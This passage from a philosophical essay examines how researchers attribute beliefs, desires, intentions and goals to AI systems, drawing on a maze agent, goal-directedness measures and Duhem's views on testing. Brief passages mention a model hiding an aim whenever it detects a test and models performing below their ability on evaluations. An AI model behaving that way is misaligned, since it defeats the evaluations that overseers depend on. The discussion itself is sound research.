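Conditions like these can rule candidates out. Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes did worse than chance, perhaps because they had learned to recognise something like a simple, positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe later work by Bürger and colleagues that found two directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede report that there is no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

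Accuracy has no counterpart for goals, as the beer example shows. The other three conditions adapt fairly well. Coherence helps with the thief case. If the story also has a detective, the model's activations carry two opposed aims, and the model can describe both characters without any conflict. A system that had both aims as its own would have to deal with the conflict between them.

### Desire: three conditions or eight

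Friedman and Duede draw three conditions on desire from the work of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. First, the state must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy. Second, it must have causal powers. Third, common-sense generalisations about desire must be largely true of it, especially that the system tends to act in ways that would satisfy that content if its beliefs were true. The model's record of the thief's aim meets the first two conditions but not the third.

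In the maze, g has a good chance of meeting all three, but the third takes more work than it may seem to. Suppose the researchers find a second direction that records where the cheese is. They change the activations so that the agent should believe the cheese is in the bottom left, when it is really in the bottom right. An agent that wants the cheese should now run to the empty bottom left. If it runs to the real cheese, the second direction probably wasn't its belief, and the test reveals little about what it wants. A mapping for desire therefore needs a mapping for belief, and researchers have to use each to test the other.

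Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, in definitions that Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* To desire an outcome is to tend to do whatever would achieve it if one's beliefs were correct. To believe something is to tend to do whatever would satisfy one's desires if it and the rest of one's beliefs were correct. Applying either definition therefore requires some assumption about the other attitude.

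Cappelen and Dever, who argue that language models do have desires, use a longer list that comes from Timothy Schroeder. A system that desires something typically:

- does whatever it believes is likely to bring it about,
- takes pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be,
- believes that it is good,
- attends to reasons to have it, and
- has its attention captured by information that bears on it.

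The remaining three items are that systems tend to desire what is good, tend to desire what they need to survive and reproduce, and normally desire pleasure and not pain. A system has to meet enough of the eight items, not all of them.

That flexibility is reasonable for people, who often want things they know are bad for them, but it is less helpful with the maze agent. The agent acts as the first item requires, and its attention may go to the cheese, but nobody has evidence that it takes pleasure in anything or believes that anything is good. The list doesn't specify whether two items out of eight are enough. The last three items concern the whole range of a system's desires, so researchers can't check them by examining a single direction.

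Patrick Butlin, by contrast, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps, Millière and Buckner report. To have desires, on his account, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and learn a coherent, integrated set of them. The maze agent plausibly meets the condition for agency, since it learned moves that are rewarded only many steps later. Nothing in the experiments suggests that it meets the conditions for desire.

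### Williams on intention

Intentions are closer to action than desires are. Someone can want to go to a party and also want to stay at home, but can't sensibly intend to do both. Williams takes five conditions on intention from work such as Michael Bratman's and applies them to two kinds of internal state in language models.

One is the function vector. Given the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; early", a model will continue with "late", although nobody has told it to supply opposites. To find a vector for this task, researchers identify the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contribute most to success. They average each head's output over many prompts of this kind and add the averages:

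v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₖ

Here āᵢ is the average output of the i-th of the k chosen heads. The sum, v, should keep what the prompts have in common and can cause the model to perform the task.

The other candidate comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers replace parts of a model with components that imitate them but have far fewer activations, making it easier to identify features and follow their effects. When a model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, some features favour a particular last word, such as "hat" or "cat", well before the model reaches it.

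Friedman and Duede summarise Williams's verdicts, which apply to both candidates:

| Condition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state has the function of making the world match its content | Plausibly met in some models |
| Temporal distality | The state can concern outcomes some way off | Met over at least ten tokens (words or parts of words), and perhaps possible over longer stretches |
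| Abstraction | Many different outcomes could satisfy the content | Plausibly met |
| Commitment | The state is stable, coheres with other intentions and ends deliberation | Doubtful, because rival words still influence the line |
| Planning | The state is a core part of a wider system of plans | Doubtful, because the states constrain one another without fully excluding one another |

Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. In the interview he suggests that intentions have a cluster of features, each present to a greater or lesser degree, so there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a state is an intention.

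Newer experiments complicate the verdicts. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of the first line of a couplet. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, as one would expect of a plan, in models with as few as one billion weights. Steering had the same effect on answers to questions, where a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. But in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on information about the coming rhyme at the end of the line, though probes could read it there in three families of models. The two results may be compatible, since steering shows that a model can respond to an inserted vector, which doesn't establish that it normally depends on one. If so, steering alone is weak evidence for a directive function.

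The verdict on abstraction also needs a qualification. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the vectors were nearly orthogonal. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention in either format. Each vector could still have abstract content within its own format, but it is hard to treat either one as the intention to give opposites. Other vectors, which Opiełka and colleagues call concept vectors, carried a concept more stably across formats.

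*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents an older alternative to Williams's five conditions, a list by Cohen and Levesque, who define intention as "choice with commitment". On this list, an intention gives the agent a problem to solve and limits which other intentions it can adopt. The agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and it need not intend every side effect it expects. This last point fits the maze agent's training quite well. The agent might have intended to reach the cheese, with arriving at the corner as a side effect, or the reverse. We couldn't tell from a feature that predicted both outcomes which one the agent intended.

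### Goals without a matching state

All these lists can serve as tests for an internal state, but interpretationists don't require such a state. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior is complex enough and beliefs and desires best explain it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the view's best-known defenders.

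Lederman and Mahowald have applied the view to language models. According to Millière and Buckner, they start by observing that models seem able to introduce new names, for instance for parts of a picture the models have drawn in text characters. Naming something new seems to require an intention to refer to it. On this view, the models have such intentions if attributing them gives the most tractable explanation of the behaviour.

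For an interpretationist, the maze agent could want the cheese even if neither g nor anything else in the network corresponds to that desire. The mapping from g to a goal would then be unnecessary, though it could still help explain how the network produces the behaviour that justifies attributing the desire to the agent. The mapping would then resemble Egan's gloss, except that interpretationists think the system really has the goal. The view also easily handles the thief case, because the model's outputs do nothing to obtain diamonds and are better explained by a desire to continue the story.

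DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many things. One could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks this would misdescribe what is going on. Chalmers has proposed speaking of quasi-desires, which explain some of what desires explain but are not claimed to be real desires. DeVita finds such explanations empty. An interpretationist can give a better reply: the vacuum cleaner's behaviour is too simple to need explaining by desires, since a short description of its program predicts it just as well.

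A harder problem is that a small change to a prompt can make a language model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that such models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants only to write poetry. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs. These replies explain the same behaviour by quite different goals, so an interpretationist needs some further reason to choose between them.

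Goldstein and Levinstein find recent coding agents more persuasive because these agents divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. They still think the question will be easier to settle for those who require an internal state, since researchers have complete access to a model's internals but much more limited evidence about its behaviour.

### Believing or merely accepting

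Friedman and Duede are much less confident in what that access can provide. In the method they criticise, researchers check a candidate state against the lists for belief, desire and intention, and name it after the list it satisfies. They object that a state can satisfy a list and still be something else. Their main example is acceptance, which Bratman distinguished from belief in 1992. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything she says in court accordingly, without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions, has to fit with the rest of her case and may concern any subject, so a state that encoded it could be mistaken for a belief.

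People distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change. Acceptance depends on the situation, so the barrister can drop her assumption when she goes home. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes, as researchers now use them, can detect such differences. They want severe tests, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

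Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of beliefs and 95% of acceptances pass a test for use. Passing that test doesn't change the odds that a state is a belief rather than an acceptance. Now suppose that 90% of beliefs but only 10% of acceptances survive a change in the stakes. Surviving that change multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Similarly, a model told to sell as many subscriptions as possible may pursue that aim through a long conversation and meet all three conditions for desire, but have taken on the aim only for this job. Withdrawing the instruction halfway through, or putting the model in a conversation where selling would be pointless, would help to distinguish such an aim from a goal.

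Friedman and Duede propose starting from behaviour across many contexts, which for a language model are mainly conversations. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, then observed whether they chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede stress that researchers can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. This is convenient for prediction, but it also means that the experiment, as they report it, doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance.

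Their best argument for putting behaviour first comes from research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals, and applying those revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who had only seen a maze agent run to the top right corner might never look for a state that responds to cheese.

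Friedman and Duede also dispute Williams's verdict on commitment. People who have settled on a plan often carry it out in a way that keeps an alternative open. A model that plans to end on "hat" but writes a line that would also suit "cat" may be doing the same. So the influence of "cat" doesn't rule out commitment, but a model that hadn't committed to either word could write the same line. A better test would leave some runs alone and suppress "hat" halfway through others. A committed model should nearly always end on "hat" in the runs left alone and switch to "cat" only when "hat" is suppressed.

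Defenders of the lists can reply that they can add conditions. If beliefs survive a change in the stakes and acceptances don't, they can add that difference to the list for belief, and researchers can record activations while they vary the stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself. That is true, but a purely behavioural test of the same difference needs the same careful variation. Internal evidence can also distinguish models that behave alike, such as one that has dropped an aim and one that hides it whenever it detects a test. The reply seems right about lists in general, but it doesn't make up for the limits of the existing experiments, many of which tested a candidate in only one or two kinds of task. Friedman and Duede also want to keep internal methods and combine them with behavioural tests.

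### When the dispute is about the list

The maze researchers' mapping covers one number in one agent. A list of conditions is a mapping too, but it covers every state of every system. If D(s, p) means that state s meets the conditions on the list with respect to outcome p, the list amounts to this:

For every s and p, if D(s, p), then s is a desire for p.

If experiments show that positive g meets the list's conditions with respect to reaching the cheese, the list implies that positive g is a desire to reach the cheese, much as Lewis thought that linking rules could follow from definitions. The researchers then have to assume the list instead of the mapping for g. This is an improvement because they can check the list against people and animals. If a list implied that dogs never want food, for example, they would have reason to doubt it before applying it to a network.

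Two researchers can therefore agree about every experiment on the maze agent and still disagree about whether it wants the cheese. On the three conditions that Friedman and Duede draw from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, it may well want it. On Butlin's account, it probably pursues the cheese without wanting it. On Schroeder's list, the answer depends on how many items are enough. For an interpretationist, it depends on whether talk of wanting explains the agent's moves better than a simpler explanation would. More runs in more mazes could settle the interpretationist's question, but not which account to choose.

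The same goes for what a state is about. On one influential approach, a state represents whatever training selected it to carry information about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that what an AI system's states represent should depend instead on the purposes of its designers and users, even if those people know nothing about its internal workings. The Romans didn't know about the minerals that made their concrete last in seawater, yet on this view those minerals had the function of resisting fractures. Suppose somebody now uses the maze agent to find the exit, which is always in the top right corner. If g helps the agent do this by tracking the corner, on the second approach it represents the corner, whatever it represented in training.

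Chalmers thinks disputes over which states are really beliefs are partly verbal, since there are several related notions and each may be useful. This is sensible as long as nobody switches notions in the middle of an argument. Suppose the researchers show that g meets the three conditions on desire, call it a goal, and then predict that the agent will resist attempts to change g. None of the three conditions involves resistance. The prediction relies on something like Williams's commitment condition, which they would need to test separately. They could make g negative for a single step, then leave the network alone and see whether g becomes positive again.

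## Can behaviour alone, or internals alone, settle which goal a system has?

Researchers can learn something about the maze agent's goal just by moving the cheese and watching where the agent goes. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even knowing what an agent would do in every possible situation isn't enough to single out its goal.

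### Same moves, different goals

Their paper is about working out what people want from what they do, but the argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value of each move in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. If π is the agent's policy, meaning everything it would do in every situation, then a planner and a reward function fit the agent when

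p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy π, not the reward function or the planner that turns the reward function into π. Every reward function is consistent with π under some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Take an agent that always runs to the cheese, wherever it is. At a junction, the left path leads to the cheese and the right path leads away from it. At least three accounts predict that the agent goes left:

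| Account | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent cheese-seeker | 1 | 0 | Takes the move with the highest reward |
| Perverse cheese-avoider | −1 | 0 | Takes the move with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule and ignores reward |

The accounts also agree at every other junction, in old and new mazes, so moving the cheese doesn't help to choose between them. On a fourth account, the agent's only goal is to make exactly the moves it makes. Its reward function gives 1 to each of those moves and 0 to all others.

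The choice of interpretation matters to anyone who wants to give the agent what it wants. They should bring it cheese if it is a competent cheese-seeker and take the cheese away if it is a perverse cheese-avoider. If it is a creature of habit, nothing they do will matter to it.

### Why the simplest account doesn't win

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the competent account to the habit account or the perverse account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any such program into a program for the agent's behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The habit account is that shortest program plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is almost as short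 as any account can be. The perverse account is the competent account with two minus signs added, so it is at most slightly longer.

If the shortest program for the agent's moves is 1,000 characters long and each extra instruction takes 20 (both numbers are invented), every account needs at least 980 characters, and the habit account needs about 1,020. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which simple operations take little space, because someone could otherwise design a language that gives their favourite account a very short name. Requiring only the reward function to be simple doesn't help, because the habit account has the simplest possible one, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the fourth account.

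An agent that always takes the best route to the cheese is easy to describe, so the competent account may be about as short as the habit account, in which case simplicity can't decide between them. For people, Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible account is more complex than its rivals, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what those people wanted would have to include such details. This part of their argument is plausible, but it is informal rather than a proof.

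To choose between the accounts, an observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward function that behaviour cannot show. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

For the maze, one could assume that an agent tends to do what brings about the things it pursues. This assumption rules out the perverse account, and it is hardly controversial, since it is part of what "pursue" ordinarily means. The steering prediction about g already relied on it. But the assumption doesn't distinguish a mistake from a second goal. If an agent ends at the corner in three mazes out of ten, it may want only the cheese and sometimes make mistakes, or it may want both the cheese and the corner and usually prefer the cheese.

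Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume noisy rationality, meaning that an agent chooses better options more often and makes only random errors. Under this assumption, they would mistake a systematic fault for a preference. If an agent always took a wrong turn at the same kind of junction, they would conclude that it liked something down that path.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

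Another approach is to ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, without asking whether it is the true one. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance takes this approach: we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and expect it to act on them. Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a numerical measure on this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

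They start with a utility function U, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They then imagine a family of agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single decision, an imaginary agent with competence β takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that action). It acts at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is large. The score compares the best predictions from this family with guessing:

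MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(D) − log(1/n))]

The sum covers the agent's decisions, and n is the number of options at each one. π_β(D) is the probability the imaginary agent gives to the action the real agent took. E is the average over what the real agent does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting β is ln 2, because e^β is then 2, e^(−β) is ½, and 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For guessing, it is ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

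A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. For the same reason, any mouse gets the same score for the goal of seeking cheese as for the goal of avoiding it, so the score cannot rule out the perverse account. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance at a goal. The mouse that always goes to the cheese would then score 0.69 for seeking cheese and −0.69 for avoiding it. This distinguishes the two goals, but only by adding a normative assumption to the formula.

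The fourth account also has a problem. If U can depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, since we can choose a U that rewards whatever it does. Researchers therefore have to decide which features of the environment U may depend on. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very insightful.

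Even with a sensible choice of features, the best-scoring goal can be the wrong one. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal region without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the region in stages, each time using an agent that was optimal for the whole region. The agent's score for its actual reward function fell as the region grew, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour therefore fit the goal of reaching only those squares.

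The score can't reliably distinguish means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent whose actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome. If the maze agent's moves affect its reward only through where it ends up, it will score at least as high for its destination as for the reward. The score also depends only on the situations the agent was in, so the cheese and the corner get the same score in the training mazes.

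### Unwilling or unable

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate effort from ability by measuring ability first, because poor results may reflect a lack of ability.

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, which shows how accurately it can measure. The researchers then simulate the towers it would build if it measured that accurately in the full task. Its score is

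GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, and the model could build towers of 18 but builds towers of 17, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its ability, even if a more capable model would have done better.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers.

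The score differs from ordinary performance. In another task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height and build them despite random disturbances. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but they did no better than the others when they also had to work out which towers to build.

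The models might have scored low because they get worse as a conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well short of its ability. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on the different tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable.

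The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the short tests. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and offer some support for it, but if a model performs below its ability on those tests too, its score will be too high. If the model in the example could really build towers of 19 centimetres, its score should be (17 − 15)/(19 − 15) = 0.5.

The score also covers only the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish tasks quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be putting little effort into the tower, or it may be competently pursuing brevity. This is the same problem as deciding whether the maze agent's trips to the corner are mistakes or a second goal.

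### Reading Alice's mind

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside an agent might help, and illustrate this with a game of poker. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been playing as if he had it. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that he probably will.

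Alice's decision is the same either way, but she reaches it by different steps. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Somebody who could read these steps would know what she wanted, but only if they knew which quantity in her brain was her estimated chance of winning and which input was the cards. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the method works only if the variables mean what they seem to mean. Looking inside therefore replaces an assumption about how well Alice pursues her goals with a mapping from her internal states to what they represent.

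### A classifier for goal-directedness

One way to avoid interpreting each internal quantity is to train a classifier on examples of systems with and without goals. Xu and Rivera (2024) try a version of this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They consider an agent more goal-directed if it looks like the product of a sparse reward function, which gives significant rewards in only a few situations. They reason that such an agent has to plan ahead because most of its moves earn almost nothing. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of agents with sparse and dense rewards gives probability q that an agent's reward was sparse, the agent's score is q/(1 − q), so q = 0.8 gives a score of 4.

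Xu and Rivera adapted this to language models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token in a text, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. They trained a classifier to distinguish the versions by their activations, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It correctly ranked the one-token models as sparsest, followed by the ten-token models and then those that learned from every token.

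This shows that the training method leaves traces in the activations and that a classifier can recognise them across two datasets, but it is weak evidence about goals. If the tokens are chosen at random, the one-token models are learning to predict the same text as the others and receive the same training signal on average. The main difference is that their signal is much noisier, so the classifier may be detecting noise. Xu and Rivera say that the classifier may have learned quirks of the fine-tuning process, and that they have no ground truth to check it against.

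In one of their own checks, they changed 70 to 80 of an agent's moves in a taxi-driving game so that it got stuck in loops. They expected their classifiers to rate the agent as less goal-directed, but the ratings hardly changed. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a system pursues some goal. It wouldn't show whether the maze agent was after the cheese or the corner.

### A thousand small networks

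In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either behaviour or internals can provide an objective measure of goals. One of their arguments against relying on internals is that different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realizability. A probe that finds the goal in one system may therefore fail in another.

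Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks that involved separating two groups of points. They then tested whether another classifier could identify which task each network had learned from its weights. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

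A linear classifier can fail to identify a system's task from its weights even when the weights determine the task. For example, a tiny network multiplies its input x by u and the result by v, so its output is uvx. One task requires a positive output for positive x, and the other requires a negative one. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both solve the first task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both solve the second. A linear classifier that reads u and v can't separate these cases because it would have to compute XOR, as with the black and white tiles in Othello. But the product uv identifies the task, since it is positive for the first and negative for the second.

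Larger networks are also harder to classify from their weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the network does. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A classifier that takes the weights as a list has to learn that all these orderings describe the same network, and 1,000 examples may be far too few for that, even if the classifier is non-linear.

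If the two tasks need different solutions, the weights must contain information about which task a network performs, since anyone can find out by running the network on a few points. If one solution works for both tasks, the classifier had nothing to find. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used, but they think there is a deeper reason.

The experiment also provides little evidence about g, because probes usually read activations rather than weights. The maze researchers' probe reads activations from one trained agent, whose neurons stay in the same order. Xu and Rivera's models all started from the same Llama-2-7B, so their neurons probably kept roughly the same roles.

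Multiple realizability still matters, but its consequences are more modest. The maze researchers would have to find a new direction for an agent that started from different random weights, but that wouldn't show that the old mapping was wrong. The experiments with logic gates showed that several mappings may fit even a single network.

A second argument is that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut may think she is travelling to the Evening Star, which is Venus, and a complete description of her brain might not mention Venus.

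Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on how mice learn tasks with several steps. The mice's brains tracked progress through the task, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If the maze agent works like this, a search for a state that means "cheese" could fail even though the agent reliably goes to the cheese.

### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

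Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They draw partly on Dennett, who holds that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

They are right that the results depend on the researchers' choices. MacDermott and colleagues have to choose which features of the environment U can depend on, and Everitt and colleagues which tests count as tests of ability. But this doesn't make the results subjective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but it is definite once we choose the road. Similarly, anyone who accepts the choices behind the mouse example will get 0.19.

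Some goal attributions also predict behaviour better than others, and moving the cheese can show which. The competent and perverse accounts always predict the same behaviour, so Rajcic and Søgaard have a better case there.

One of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues is weaker. In a maze without cheese, every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as an optimal cheese-seeker. They object that the mouse's score for seeking cheese is still 0, whatever it does. But 0 seems right for a measure of evidence, because the mouse's moves give no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

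They have a stronger point about how finely we should describe goals. A tennis player may want to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it in less than an hour. The maze agent's goal could be any cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese within the next 50 moves. Researchers can design a test to distinguish any two descriptions that predict different behaviour, but there are always more descriptions, and no finite number of tests can rule out all but one.

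### Putting the two together

Arghal and colleagues combined evidence from behaviour and internals. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model sometimes made moves that were not on any shortest route. The researchers couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether it was failing to pursue the goal or had misread the map.

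They therefore trained a probe to recover the map from the model's activations. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the recovered one. Together, the moves and the probe suggest that the model was often pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid, which neither could have shown alone.

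The evidence has gaps. There are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real map slightly better than the recovered one, so the recovered map can't be exactly what the model was using. Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's picture of the grid. Editing a single layer at the positions the probe read had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they edited all the layers at once at certain positions in the text, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

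Some mistakes may also have another explanation. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. This could well be the cause, but it is consistent with both distraction and a weak goal of collecting keys.

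For the maze agent, combining behavioural and internal evidence could rule out one simple version of the habit account, in which the network stores a list of moves for each maze. If researchers change the direction that records the cheese's location and the agent then takes a sensible route to the false location, even in mazes it has never seen, the network isn't following a stored list.

Looking inside the network won't rule out the perverse account. Suppose the last layer assigns each move a number and the agent takes the move with the highest one. We can call that number the move's value to the agent, or its badness, and say that the agent always chooses the worst move. Nothing in the network favours either description. But both predict the same result for every intervention, so we can safely follow ordinary usage and say that the agent pursues what it reliably chooses.

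Distinguishing mistakes from a second goal matters more because it affects what we should expect the agent to do. If the agent goes to the corner because it has misjudged where the cheese is, correcting the direction that records the cheese's location should send it to the cheese. If it still goes to the corner, and finds short routes there even when walls block the usual path, a second goal becomes more likely. But the agent might instead have a planning bias, such as judging every route that leads away from the top right to be worse than it is. A strong enough bias would produce the same trips to the corner, so the researchers would have to find out how the network compares routes to tell the bias from a second goal.

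## When a prediction fails, is the goal claim or the mapping at fault?

Suppose the steering experiment on the maze agent fails. The researchers make g negative at the tenth step and hold it there, but the agent still goes to the cheese. Perhaps it never had the goals they attributed to it. Perhaps it has them, but g doesn't control which one it pursues. The change to the activations may also have been too small to affect its behavior. The prediction assumed that none of these was true, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is.

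### Duhem on what an experiment can refute

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrates the problem with polarised light, in which the vibrations keep to one plane. F. E. Neumann had assumed that these vibrations are parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a certain beam of polarised light should form light and dark bands where it meets its reflection from a glass plate. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

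But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures how bright the light is. Henri Poincaré showed that one can keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring brightness with the average potential energy instead, the energy stored when the vibration deforms the medium. This repair changes a correspondence rule but not the hypothesis about the vibration. The maze researchers can likewise keep "the agent pursues the cheese" and look for a different number from which to infer it.

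*Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) sets out two claims from Duhem's argument: physicists never test a hypothesis on its own, and a failed prediction shows that at least one of the hypotheses tested together is wrong, but not which one. In Carnap's terms, the failure refutes the conjunction TC and leaves open whether to change T or C.

If a hypothesis has no fixed linking rule, its defenders can protect it indefinitely. According to the law of inertia, a body free of outside influences moves in a straight line at constant speed. We observe motion only relative to something else, so the law has no experimental meaning until somebody chooses a frame of reference. Any motion is straight and uniform in some frame, so if the law fails relative to the earth, its defender can try the sun, and then the stars. Duhem therefore counts the choice of frame as part of the law's statement, so that each frame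 gives a different law. A team that picks a new direction w after every failed steering experiment is protecting its goal claim in the same way.

Duhem thought that physicists decide what to change by good sense, because logic doesn't settle it. Jean-Baptiste Biot kept repairing the theory that light consists of particles until Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Biot then gave up, although he could have made further repairs without contradicting himself. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that each side in a dispute claims to have it. Probabilities can make part of good sense more precise.

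### How a weak mapping protects the goal claim

Let G be the goal claim, that the agent has two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. Let M be the mapping, here the claim that g is the number through which such goals would control the moves. M is conditional, so it can be true even if G is false.

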